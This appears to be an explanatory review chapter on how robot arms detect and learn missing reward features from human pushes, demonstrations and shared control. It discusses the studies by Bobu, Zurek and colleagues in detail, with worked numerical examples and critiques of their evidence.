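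A person can also avoid the ambiguity by moving an object instead of the arm. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the user moves an object, such as the laptop, while the robot's motion stays the same, so any change in the features must come from that object. This separates the effects of objects that a push would mix together, but it works only for preferences about things the user can move. To show that she wants the cup held upright, she still has to take hold of the arm.

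## Twelve people demonstrate how to carry a cup

The robot has more time to compute with a demonstration than with a push, because the person guides the arm through the whole task and the robot can analyse the recording afterwards. Bobu and colleagues could therefore compute the joint belief over θ and β for demonstrations instead of estimating β separately.

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand while its motors supported its weight. After some practice, they moved a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard to a point just above a table, passing across a laptop. The robot's features were always speed, distance from the table and the laptop penalty. In each of four scenarios, the researchers told participants which feature to prioritise, and so knew whether the robot could represent what each person was trying to do.

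### A table of 171 combinations

Each of the three weights can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 settings. Bobu and colleagues drop the all-zero setting and scale the others to length 1. Some settings, such as (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1), then become identical, which leaves 19 different weight vectors. They use nine values for β: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The robot's belief is therefore a table of 19 × 9 = 171 probabilities, all equal at the start.

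To get the sample of trajectories that replaces the sum in the choice model, Bobu and colleagues draw random weight vectors and run a standard trajectory optimiser, which finds a good path for each. They collect 1,500 such trajectories and use this approximation:

P(demonstration | θ, β) ≈ exp(−β × cost of the demonstration under θ) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost under θ) over the 1,500 trajectories

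After each demonstration, the robot uses these probabilities to update the table by Bayes' rule.

Bobu and colleagues concede that this way of sampling has no theoretical justification, but find that it works well in practice. It affects what β means, because for any given θ, the best-fitting β is the one at which the model's average cost over the sampled trajectories equals the cost of the demonstration. Suppose there are four sampled trajectories, with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. At β = 0 the model weights them equally, and their average cost is 1.5. At β = 1 it gives more weight to the lower-cost ones, and the average falls to about 0.5. So a demonstration with a cost of 0.5 fits β = 1. One with a cost of 0 fits the highest β in the table, and one with a cost of 1.5 or more fits the lowest.

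The estimate therefore compares a person's movement with 1,500 computer-generated ones, each of which scores well under some weighting of the robot's own features. If the sample also included clumsy movements, the same demonstration would get a higher β. The method probably makes people look somewhat less rational than they are, which helps the robot notice a missing feature but also makes false alarms more likely.

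### The flag and its threshold

With this table, the robot raises its flag if the most probable β is below the threshold ε for all 19 weight vectors. Bobu and colleagues do not give a number for ε, but they suggest calibrating it with a few simulated trajectories like those in three examples they work through. In the first, the optimiser produced a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, and the belief peaked at the correct weights (0, 1, 0) and the highest β. In the second, a real person demonstrated the same thing, and the belief had a lower peak, at the same weights and a moderately high β. In the third, the optimiser produced a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a preference the robot could not represent, and the belief spread almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β. A sensible threshold lies between the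 β of the imperfect human demonstration and these lowest values.

For the real demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues report the robot's beliefs but not how many demonstrations would have been flagged. The table below sorts the results into four outcomes. In a *correct acceptance*, the robot's model includes the feature and assigns high confidence to the right weights. In a *correct detection*, the model lacks the feature and assigns low confidence to every hypothesis. In a *miss*, the model lacks the feature but assigns high confidence to some hypothesis. In an *ambiguous signal*, the belief does not clearly favour either conclusion.

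| What people tried to do | Did the robot know this feature? | From one demonstration | From all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct acceptance for ten people, ambiguous for two | Correct acceptance |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Correct detection in the example shown | Correct detection |
| The same, from a different position | No | Miss for some people, correct detection for others | Ambiguous, but closer to a detection |
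| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Ambiguous | Correct acceptance |

### Away from the laptop

Most participants found it easy to avoid the laptop. In the demonstration Bobu and colleagues highlight, the belief peaked at the correct weights (0, 0, 1) with β = 100, the top of the range. Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave similar results.

The value is so high partly because of how the designer defined the feature. The penalty applies only near the laptop, so any path that stays outside the penalty's radius is perfect under the weights (0, 0, 1), however slow or winding, and people don't need much skill to produce one.

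The other two participants came too close to the laptop, but they may have cared about it as much as the others did. It is hard to control a cup's angle, avoid collisions and keep a distance from objects all at once, according to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026).

When the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, the weights were still right, but the peak was at a β of about 1 instead of 100, because a single β has to fit everybody. In the example with four sampled trajectories, suppose ten people's demonstrations had a cost of 0 and two people's had a cost of 3. The average is 0.5, so the best β is 1. The ten careful demonstrations alone would have fitted the highest value available.

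At the same time, the belief about the weights became more concentrated, meaning the robot was surer what people wanted even though it was less sure they would do it precisely. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they make it harder to choose the threshold ε. With ε = 3, the combined demonstrations would probably have raised the flag even though the robot's features were complete. A designer who had looked mainly at perfect simulated demonstrations, where β is 100, could choose such a value. The robot could give each demonstration its own β and share only the weights between them, so that two careless people would not lower the β estimate for the other ten.

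### Away from the body

In the second scenario, participants kept the cup away from their bodies to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes. No weighting of speed, table and laptop makes that a good path. With the single demonstration that Bobu and colleagues show, the robot's confidence was low for every hypothesis. With all twelve demonstrations, even more of the probability moved to the lowest values of β.

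The combined result is stronger evidence than a single demonstration. Two careless people among twelve lowered β only to about 1, because the other ten had followed the laptop feature closely. Here, by contrast, no hypothesis fitted the group, so the estimate of β stayed at the bottom of its range.

As with pushes, the robot does not learn what it is missing just by having low confidence. If it did not ask for help, it would keep carrying cups as before.

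Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, writes that the algorithm always inferred low values of β for poorly explained demonstrations, however many there were. That claim fits this scenario, but the journal article also describes a scenario that contradicts it.

### Confident in the wrong goal

The researchers repeated the instruction to keep the cup away from the body, but participants now started from a different position. The arm's start and end points did not change. All twelve people moved the cup away from themselves. Some of their paths also stayed well away from the laptop, while others took the shortest route around the person, regardless of where the laptop was.

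The robot correctly had low confidence in every hypothesis for the paths that ignored the laptop, but it was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop for a path that also avoided it. Bobu and colleagues attribute this high confidence to *feature correlation*, meaning that a feature the robot knows happens to vary with the one it lacks.

The laptop penalty makes this mistake especially easy. A path outside the radius incurs no penalty under the weights (0, 0, 1), so it gets the highest β in the table whatever the person's reason for taking it. One confident hypothesis is enough to prevent the flag, so the robot can never flag a demonstration that stays outside the radius.

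Bobu and colleagues consider the inferred weights reasonable even in this case, because the robot either does the task well using another feature or has low confidence. That is true only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If the owner puts the laptop away, the robot no longer has any reason to keep hot coffee off her lap, and its belief contains no sign of the problem.

Bobu and colleagues suggest one use of the belief that would make the error worse. The robot can plan to minimise the average of β × cost over its belief, to prioritise what it is most certain about. A wrong hypothesis with β = 100 then counts 10,000 times as much as an equally probable one with β = 0.01.

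With all twelve demonstrations combined, the robot's confidence was low again, although the laptop hypothesis had a slightly higher β than the rest. The paths that ignored the laptop did not fit that hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations can reveal a missing feature if enough of them break the correlation.

If all the demonstrations share the correlation, adding more makes the robot more confident in the wrong hypothesis. Suppose a quarter of the 1,500 sampled trajectories stay outside the laptop's radius and the rest go well inside it. One demonstration that stays outside then makes the laptop hypothesis with β = 100 about four times as probable as the hypothesis that the person moved at random. After twelve such demonstrations, the factor is 4¹², or about 17 million.

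Other methods face the same problem. *CIVIL* (2025), on robots that learn from camera images, notes that misleading correlations in what the robot observes will make it fail no matter how many demonstrations people provide. In a household example from *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot could take a single demonstration to mean that it should stay close to the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or move in curves.

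Changing the layout helps more than repeating the demonstration. The second and third scenarios differ only in where the person was, and that was enough to make the laptop a plausible explanation for some of the paths. Demonstrations from both positions would therefore have given the robot better evidence than twice as many from one position. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, none of the models could use corrections of the robot's motion to learn that a feature depended on the laptop. They all marked the area around the starting positions of the laptop and the cup instead. After a person moved the laptop away, one model learned something close to the true feature.

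### Close to the table

In the fourth scenario, participants kept the cup close to the table, a preference the robot could represent. The robot adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the path it scores best drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, in a smoother and more natural movement.

The difference in cost can be large. Suppose the cup starts 45 centimetres above the table and the path has ten points. A steady descent has heights of 45, 40, 35 and so on down to 0, which add up to 225 centimetres. A path that reaches the table at the third point and stays there has heights of 45, 22.5 and then 0, which add up to 67.5 centimetres. The robot therefore assigns the steady descent, which is the natural movement, more than three times the cost.

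Bobu and colleagues show one demonstration. After it, the belief had several peaks at weight vectors that strongly favoured staying close to the table, but none clearly stood out. A gradual descent also looks like a compromise between moving little and staying low, and some of the 19 vectors represent that compromise.

Together, the twelve demonstrations gave the right weights, (0, 1, 0), with a reasonably high β. Small advantages multiply across demonstrations, so if each one were only 1.5 times as probable under the correct weights as under the next-best ones, all twelve together would be about 130 times as probable. The same effect strengthens a wrong hypothesis when features are correlated. Here it helped the robot because its list of features included the one people had in mind.

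An owner at home would probably give one or two demonstrations rather than twelve, so her robot would get the ambiguous signal. If its threshold were too high, it might ask her for a feature it already has.

The robot's doubt is partly justified, because the designer's formula for its "distance to the table" feature doesn't quite match what people mean by keeping a cup close to a table. Bobu (2023) observes in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that "close" means different things to different people and in different contexts. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024) reports a similar gap. The system's designers wrote a formula for the area in front of a person that a robot should avoid, but the robot learned a larger area from people's examples. The paper attributes the difference to people wanting to keep the robot further away.

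Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for features that are harder to picture, such as the total energy of a system or a feature learned by a neural network. People can't easily demonstrate something they can't see, so even a careful person's demonstrations may look erratic when measured by such a feature.

### Twelve people and three features

The experiment shows that each of these outcomes can happen, but gives little evidence of how often. If ten people in twelve give a clear demonstration, the true share of people who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. For the scenario with correlated features, Bobu and colleagues do not say how many of the twelve paths misled the robot, so we can't estimate even a rough rate of misses. Any such rate would also depend on where the laptop and the person were.

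The experiment was also simpler than a home in ways that favour the method. Participants knew the one thing they had to prioritise, while an owner might care about several things at once and give some more attention than others. All the participants used the same arm for the same movement.

Three is also a small number of features. The robot detects a missing feature only if no hypothesis explains the demonstration, so each feature a designer adds is another chance of an accidental explanation. Suppose each known feature had an independent 10% chance of accounting for a path that a person took for some other reason. The robot would miss the real reason 27% of the time with three features and 88% of the time with twenty. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer hypothesis space needs more, and more varied, demonstrations to reveal a missing feature. Bobu's 2020 summary leaves open how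 many would be enough.

The table of combinations also grows quickly. With three possible values for each weight, d features give 3ᵈ − 2ᵈ different weight vectors, which is 19 for three features and 58,025 for ten. Bobu and colleagues suggest that larger problems would need either random sampling from the belief or a single best estimate of θ and β instead of the full table.

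## Shared control when the person wants something the robot does not know

After a demonstration, the robot has a complete recording to analyse. Someone who steers an arm with a joystick needs help while she is still moving, so the robot has to guess her goal from the part of the movement it has seen so far. In *shared autonomy*, also called shared control, the arm's motion combines her command with a movement the robot suggests:

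motion = a × her command + (1 − a) × the robot's suggestion

Here a is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1, and the robot's suggestion is the best next movement towards the goal it thinks she has. The technique is meant largely for people with disabilities who operate a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A joystick can control only some of the arm's movements at a time, so users have to keep switching modes, which makes tasks slow and tiring. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) report that, in surveys, disabled adults who operate such arms preferred sharing control to steering alone and to full automation. Choosing the value of a is the hard part. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that too little help leaves the user with most of the work, while too much can erode her sense of control.

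### Help towards the wrong goal

Most shared-control systems infer the person's goal from a fixed list. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the true goal is not on the list in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. Eighteen people used a joystick to steer a real robot arm between two objects and grasp a third one behind them, but the robot's list contained only the two in front. The robot's confidence in a goal depended mostly on how close its hand was to that object, so it became more confident in the wrong goals as people steered toward the right one.

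People did significantly better without the robot's help. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 with help and 1.6 without it, and nobody preferred the assisted version. One participant thought the task was impossible, because the robot kept alternating between the two objects it knew. People could finish only because Belsare and colleagues had capped the robot's share of control at 80%.

Measuring confidence by probability instead of distance does not solve the problem. Suppose a robot knows a green goal and a purple goal, assumes β = 1, and sees a movement that is 20 units worse than the best movement toward green and 30 units worse than the best movement toward purple. Neither goal explains the movement well, but green is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as purple. The robot therefore assigns green a probability of more than 99.99% and takes over.

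### A confidence estimate for each goal

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) bases the amount of help on β instead. The robot has a cost function for each goal it knows. For reaching a point, the cost can be the hand's distance from that point, added up along the path. For a skill such as pouring, the cost function can be a neural network.

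After t time steps, the robot calculates the *wasted cost* W for each goal:

W = cost of the path so far + cost of the best way to finish from here − cost of the best complete path from the start

A person who has moved perfectly towards the goal has wasted nothing. The robot estimates β from W much as Bobu and colleagues' robot did from the wasted effort of a push, again using bell curves to approximate the sums in the Boltzmann choice model:

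β̂ = tk / (2W)

Here k is the number of dimensions of an action, so tk counts the dimensions of the whole movement so far. Dividing W by t matters because even a good operator wastes more in total the longer she steers. Zurek and colleagues also add a prior that favours low values of β, with a strength λ:

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + W))

The robot picks the most likely goal, using each goal's own β̂, and sets the person's share of control from the confidence in that goal:

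a = 1 if β̂ is 1 or less, and 1/β̂ otherwise

For illustration, take k = 3, λ = 3 and ten time steps:

| Wasted cost for the most likely goal | β̂ | Person's share of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20% |
| 4.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 1 | 100% |
| 27 | 0.5 | 100% |

With these settings, even a perfect operator keeps full control for the first two steps, because the prior keeps β̂ at or below 1 until there is enough evidence. In the example with the green and purple goals, β̂ is about 0.65 for green and 0.45 for purple, so the robot does not interfere. The robot may still assign green a much higher probability than purple, but that probability only determines which goal it would help with.

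Because β depends on the units of cost, a robot that helps only when β is above 1 may help if its designer measures distance in metres but do nothing if she uses centimetres.

### Adding a goal to the list

The robot also applies Bobu and colleagues' test to its list of known goals. If β̂ is below a threshold ε for every goal on the list, the robot asks the person to teach it a new one. She demonstrates the task a few times, steering without the robot's help so that its assumptions about the task don't affect the demonstrations.

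The robot then trains a neural network as the cost function for the new goal. Training lowers the cost of the person's trajectories and raises the cost of trajectories that are nearly optimal under the current network, so that low-cost trajectories come to resemble the person's. The robot adds this cost function to its list of goals and treats it like the others. This differs from learning one missing feature, because the new cost function covers a whole task.

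A longer list of goals takes more computation, although the robot can plan for them in parallel. It also makes the next unknown goal harder to detect, just as extra features do for the kitchen robot.

### Three tasks with an expert

Zurek and colleagues first tested the method with an expert who used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm with seven joints. Six keys moved the hand and two rotated it, and the robot updated its estimates twice a second. The robot knew a green goal and a purple goal. The expert moved the arm to the green goal, then to a red goal the robot did not know, and finally poured out a cup at a place the robot did not know.

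The method was compared with *policy blending*, which Dragan and Srinivasa formalised in 2013. In this version, β was fixed at 1 and the person's share of control shrank as the hand approached the predicted goal.

When the expert steered towards the green goal, the robot's confidence in that goal rose, its confidence in the purple goal stayed low, and both methods gradually took over and produced smooth paths. When the expert steered towards the red goal, confidence in both known goals stayed low, so the confidence-based method left the expert in full control. Policy blending pulled the arm towards the green goal as it passed nearby, and the expert had to work against it. The same happened with pouring. After the robot had learned the two new tasks, its confidence in them rose during the movement and it began to help.

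### Eleven users

The user study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and used the same simulator. The eleven participants, ten of them men, were aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background. They did the three tasks without help, with policy blending and with the confidence-based method, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers showed them the intended path before each task. After their first attempts at the two tasks the robot did not know, participants gave five demonstrations of each, then repeated them with the confidence-based method.

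Effort is the number of keys pressed, relative to unaided steering. Error is the sum of squared differences between the intended path and the actual one. "No worse" means a statistical test ruled out a disadvantage larger than the stated margin.

| Task | Confidence-based method compared with | Effort | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | No help | Lower (p < 0.0001) | Lower (p = 0.0013) |
| Known goal | Policy blending | No worse, margin 0.065 | No worse, margin 0.26 |
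| Both unknown tasks, before learning | Policy blending | Lower (p = 0.0005) | Lower (p = 0.005) |
| Unknown goal, before learning | No help | No worse, margin 0.035 | No worse, margin 1.4 |
| Pouring, before learning | No help | No worse, margin 0.03 | No worse, margin 4.5 |
| Unknown tasks, after learning | No help | Lower (p < 0.0001) | No test reported |

The results before learning support the central claim that confident help towards the wrong goal is worse than no help. The evidence that the method is as accurate as unaided steering is weaker for pouring, because a margin of 4.5 is large on a plot of errors that only goes up to 15. Policy blending did well on Zurek and colleagues' measure of smoothness in the pouring task, but only because it forced people smoothly to the wrong place.

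After learning, the robot reduced effort for the simple unknown goal but did not improve error or smoothness. Zurek and colleagues report a larger benefit for pouring, with less effort and smoother movement (p = 0.0054). The degrees of freedom they give for effort fit a test that pools both tasks, and such a test does not confirm the result for pouring alone. They also don't mention repeating the unaided trials after the five demonstrations, so part of the improvement may be due to practice.

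On the questionnaire, people rated both kinds of help highly for the known goal. For the unknown tasks, they gave low ratings to everything except the confidence-based method after learning. People did not experience getting full control back as assistance, even though it prevented harm.

Participants repeated the tasks they had just taught, so the study does not show whether the robot could still help if the cup or the target moved. The researchers also asked every participant for demonstrations at a fixed point in the session, so they did not measure how often the test with ε would have correctly triggered a request, or triggered one when there was nothing new to learn.

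An unknown goal directly behind a known one would be a harder test. The person's path is perfect for the known goal until she reaches it, so the robot would be confident that she wanted that goal and would resist when she tried to continue past it. The robot's own help could add to this misplaced confidence. When cost is the hand's distance from a goal, the help moves the hand closer and lowers the wasted cost, which raises β̂ even if the person is steering no better.

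### A clumsy user with a known goal

In the table of illustrative values, a person who wastes 12 units on the way to a known goal gets the same β̂ of 1 as someone heading somewhere new, so the robot gives both full control. That is right for the second person, but the first loses the help she needs, and she gets less help the more her hand shakes. Waiting doesn't necessarily solve this, because if she wastes a constant amount at each step, W grows in proportion to t and β̂ levels off.

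If β̂ also falls below ε, the robot asks her to teach it a goal it already has. It then adds a second version of that goal, trained on her shaky movements.

Zurek and colleagues concede that an extremely noisy operator with a known goal might appear to be doing something new. Their study did not measure how often this happens. The known-goal task shows only that the robot still helped eleven mostly technical people using a keyboard. Zurek and colleagues didn't add noise to anyone's input, compare steadier users with less steady ones, or include people with motor impairments. They also note that a simulator does not reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm with a joystick. The study does suggest how a false alarm could hurt the person, who would get full control and therefore no help. On the known goal, people without help made significantly more errors and pressed more keys. Losing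 that help would probably be worse for a person with a tremor.

The robot could instead compare a person with her own past behaviour. Jonnavittula and colleagues' *SARI* trains a classifier to detect whether the current movement resembles any earlier interaction, and returns control to the person if it does not. Between interactions, the robot retrains on everything the person has done, so it needs no separate teaching phase. Such a robot could learn to recognise the movements of a user whose hand always shakes in the same way, but it might still mistake her movements on an unusually bad day for a new task. The researchers also ran a pilot test with a disabled user who regularly operates a wheelchair-mounted arm. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) criticises both methods for adding new tasks without improving the robot's help with tasks it already knows.

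Another approach is to model the user's accidental commands. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) distinguishes the command a person meant to give from the one the interface registered. If a robot knows that a user often presses the wrong control, it can treat a stray command as weak evidence about her goal.

### Proposing goals instead of listing them

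More recent systems are designed to make unknown goals rarer. Belsare and colleagues' robot uses a camera on its hand to find objects and treats each one as a possible goal. In the task with the hidden third object, people were significantly faster with this method than with the incomplete list. But detecting objects cannot show the robot that someone wants to pour. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) also uses a camera to find possible targets. The correct target was among the candidates in all 20 steps tested, but the data were recordings of a single operator, and the robot did not assist.

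Language models can propose actions as well as objects. In Liu, Shah and colleagues' *Casper* (2025), a model that processes images and text suggests possible tasks, and the system runs it several times in parallel to infer which one the user is doing. The robot offers help only if enough of the runs agree, and it asks for confirmation before acting. Thirteen users completed 89% of their tasks with it, against 76% when steering alone and 45% or less with two older kinds of assistance. Because this confidence measures agreement among the model's own guesses, the robot will be confident in the wrong task if all the runs make the same mistake.

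In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new goals throughout the interaction. For each goal, the robot compares the direction of the user's command with the direction it would suggest. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every goal, the robot gives the user full control, and the language model takes the rejected goals into account when it proposes new ones.

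This test is lenient. If three goals lie evenly spaced around the hand, any push across the table is within 60 degrees of one of them, so the robot always finds a goal that seems to fit. A clumsy user is therefore less likely to lose the robot's help, but an unknown goal is harder to detect. Fu and colleagues limit the effect of a missed detection by giving the robot only 10% of the control, and only when its belief in a goal exceeds 80%.

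Twelve people tested the system on a real arm, and eleven preferred it to the alternatives, including *Casper*, which they said kept interrupting with wrong guesses. The system was about as fast and successful as unaided steering, but people spent less time at the joystick. In the scene where the robot had no prepared skills, they had to steer through the whole task the first time. The robot then wrote its own skills from what they had done, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded.

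## Teaching a robot arm the feature it is missing

When Zurek and colleagues' robot met an unknown goal, it learned a new cost function for the whole task. If an owner pushes a cup of hot coffee away from her body, the robot arm has less to learn. It already knows how to bring cups to the table and lacks only a feature for how close the cup comes to her. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks her to teach it that feature, then uses the feature to reinterpret the push.

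### From a push to a new feature

The robot follows its planned path until the owner pushes it. It estimates β̂ from the push, as described earlier. If β̂ is above a threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise, it stops and asks her for a set of *feature traces*, which are movements that show where the missing feature is strong and where it is weak. It trains a small neural network on them and adds the network to its list of features with a weight of 0.

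A weight of 0 leaves the robot's plan unchanged. The traces teach the robot to measure how close the cup is to her, but not whether she minds. To learn that, the robot applies the standard update to the original push, using the longer list of features.

For example, suppose the planned path passes her body and the new feature adds up to 2.2 along it, but only 1.2 along the path as she deformed it. With a learning rate of 1, the feature's weight rises from 0 to 1. Her hand also dropped a little during the push, so the table-distance total fell by 0.5. Bobu and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most, so the table weight stays the same.

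This works only if the network has learned the new feature well enough for it to change more than the others. Otherwise, the distance to the table may still change most, and the robot would learn to carry cups lower instead.

Giving the traces moves the arm off its path, so the researchers put it back where it was before the lesson. It then continues with a new plan.

### What a trace contains

To teach the robot to keep away from the owner, she puts its hand right in front of her body and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot assumes that the feature is highest at the start of the trace and falls along the way to its lowest at the end. The end point therefore also shows how far away is far enough.

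With a trace, she only has to get the order of the positions roughly right. If she instead gave the robot a number for each position, it would need many numbers, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

A single trace gives the network little information about the rest of the room. If every trace started low and ended high, the network might learn height instead of distance. The method works best when traces start at different heights and go in different directions.

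### Training on order and on matching ends

The network has two layers of 64 units. It takes the state of the arm and the objects around it as input and outputs one number, φ, for how strongly the feature is present. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the journal extension of the study, splits the training loss into two parts.

The ordering part uses every pair of states from the same trace. It starts from a probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′:

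P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) ÷ (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann choice model for two options with β = 1, except that the feature value replaces the reward. It allows for small slips, such as a hand that drifts back for a moment. The loss is then:

ordering loss = −(sum of log P(earlier state > later state) over all such pairs)

If the network gives the earlier state a value of 3 and the later one a value of 1, P is 88% and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it swaps the two values, P is 12% and the pair adds 2.13.

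Order alone leaves each trace free to float up or down. The network could let one trace run from 9 to 6 and another from 3 to 0. Both would be in perfect order, although both start right beside the owner. The matching part therefore pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other trace, and does the same for the ends:

matching loss = −(sum of log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s) over all such pairs)

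A pair adds the least to the matching loss, 1.39, when its two values are equal, and it adds 2.25 when they differ by 2. The total loss is the ordering loss plus ten times the matching loss.

A trace with m states gives m(m − 1)/2 ordered pairs, and N traces give N(N − 1) matching pairs. The traces in the journal version's experiments had 31 states on average:

| Traces of 31 states | Ordered pairs | Matching pairs |
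|---|---|---|
| 1 | 465 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,860 | 12 |
| 10 | 4,650 | 90 |

Bobu and colleagues found that with so few matching pairs, the start and end values could still vary widely from trace to trace after training. They therefore add each matching pair to the data five times, on top of the factor of ten. Together, these corrections give the 90 matching pairs the weight of 4,500, about the same as the ordered pairs.

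Many of the ordered pairs are redundant, because 30 comparisons between neighbouring states are enough to put 31 states in order. According to Bobu and colleagues, giving the same trace ten times would be no different from giving it once.

The loss also does not use distances. Suppose a trace has three states, at 0, 5 and 30 centimetres from a laptop, and the network gives the first and last states values of 1 and 0. The loss is then lowest if the middle state gets 0.5, although a feature that fell evenly with distance would be 0.83 there. If the robot records positions at regular time intervals, the shape it learns depends partly on how fast the person moves the arm along the trace. Several traces at different speeds should average out some of this effect.

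For some features, no path leads steadily from the highest value to the lowest, so the person can label the start or end of a trace with a percentage. A start labelled 30% means that the feature there is 30% of the way from its minimum to its maximum, and the matching loss accounts for this.

### Why not ask for demonstrations?

The robot could instead ask for demonstrations of the whole task and use *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns the whole reward directly from positions, without a list of features. The network can fit almost any demonstration, but so can many other networks, and the robot needs a lot of varied data to tell them apart.

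Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why traces might work better than demonstrations. A demonstration has to teach the robot both what matters and how to trade it off against other things, while a trace teaches a single feature. Demonstrations also stay on good paths, so the robot never sees the cup directly above the laptop, which is where a trace begins. And a demonstration only shows that a path is good as a whole, whereas a trace ranks the states along it.

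Traces can also break the correlation between body and laptop that misled the robot in the demonstration experiment. An owner can start a trace at her body and guide the arm towards the laptop, a movement that no sensible demonstration would include.

A robot could in principle also find its features without being taught. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2025) select state features automatically and build compact reward models from them. The resulting policies closely matched expert behaviour in several simulated or physical robotic environments. With this approach people don't have to give traces, but they also can't use them to tell the robot directly what it has overlooked.

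### Six features on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the traces with an expert who knew how the algorithm worked and a real seven-jointed arm:

| Feature | What it measures | How the expert taught it | Traces available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up down to the table | 20 |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright | From upside down to upright | 20 |
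| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to a laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards | 20 |
| Test laptop location | The same, with the laptop in a new place | The same, with the laptop in several places | 40 |
| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, counting more in front of them than at their side | From right in front of the person outwards, and further to the front than to the side | 20 |
| Between objects | Closeness to either of two objects and, less strongly, to the line between them | A mixture of traces, some with labelled values | 40 |

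The researchers then compared each learned feature with the formula the expert had in mind, at 10,000 positions spread evenly across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared difference by that of an untrained network, so an error of 1 is no better than random. They repeated the training ten times for each number of traces, with different selections from the recorded set.

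The learned features were far better than random ones (F(1,113) = 372, p < 0.0001). With more traces, the error fell (p < 0.0001) and the results depended less on which traces the robot got (p = 0.0072). Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The feature for the space between two objects needed more, and even then the robot learned only its rough shape.

An untrained network is a weak baseline, though. The laptop feature is zero everywhere more than 30 centimetres from the laptop, which is probably most of the arm's reach, so a network that always output zero would also have a fairly small error. Bobu and colleagues' maps of the learned features are better evidence, because they show high values in the right places.

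### Positions and orientations

The results above come from networks given only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature, because the full input gave worse results. That input has 36 numbers, of which 27 are coordinates of the seven joints and two objects and 9 describe the hand's orientation. Trained on all 36, the network learned every feature less accurately, and the proxemics and test laptop location features much less accurately.

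Bobu and colleagues blame *spurious correlations*, meaning inputs that vary together in the traces but not in general. For example, the robot's hand may turn as a person guides the arm away from her body, and a network trained on only a few traces can't tell which change she meant. A larger input makes this worse. If the robot had supplied every available joint angle, position and rotation, the input would have had 97 numbers, many of them redundant.

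A robot at home would have to choose between positions and orientations itself. The researchers had the robot train one network on positions and another on orientations, using half the traces, then test both on the other half and keep the kind of input that gave the lower loss. This picked the right input in about 85% of experiments and removed the problem for the two affected features, but results varied more because a wrong choice made the feature worse. The robot could also ask the person which kind of input matters.

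Neither answer would help with a feature that needs both, such as keeping the cup upright only when it is near the laptop. Features that depend on speed are also a problem. Bobu and colleagues mention that slowing down near objects may be hard to teach with informative traces, and a network that takes only positions as input could not represent it.

### Against deep inverse reinforcement learning

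A good feature is useful only if it improves the reward the robot learns. In each of three tasks, the arm knew the coffee feature and one other but lacked a third, which was the laptop, table or proxemics feature. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and the other known feature and none to coffee, so the robot also had to learn to ignore coffee.

The comparison method was a deep version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its network had two layers of 128 units and also received the known features. The researchers gave it varied demonstrations, some about each feature and some about both, which had 61 states on average. The traces had 39 states in the 2020 version of the study and 31 in the 2022 version, for what appears to be the same experiment. By either count, the demonstrations contained more data than the traces.

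| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error of the learned reward over the 10,000 positions | Lower with traces for any amount of data (p < 0.0001) |
| Variation between training runs, with ten traces or demonstrations | Lower with traces (p = 0.0254) |
| Quality of the paths the robot planned between 100 random pairs of start and end points | Better with traces (p = 0.0001) |

The journal version adds that the best paths under the true reward were more probable under the reward learned from traces. The comparison method's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the method overfitted and concede that more data might solve this, though it would mean more work for the person.

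The test favours traces in one respect, because the researchers built the true reward as a weighted sum of features, which is the form their method assumes. A real owner's preferences may not fit that form. The result still shows that when a robot is missing one simple feature, ten traces about that feature help more than ten demonstrations of the task.

### Twelve people with a cursor

Expert traces don't show whether a robot's owner could give good ones. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers tested this in a simulator, where people dragged the arm with a cursor. The twelve participants, eleven of them men, were aged 18 to 30 and all had technical backgrounds.

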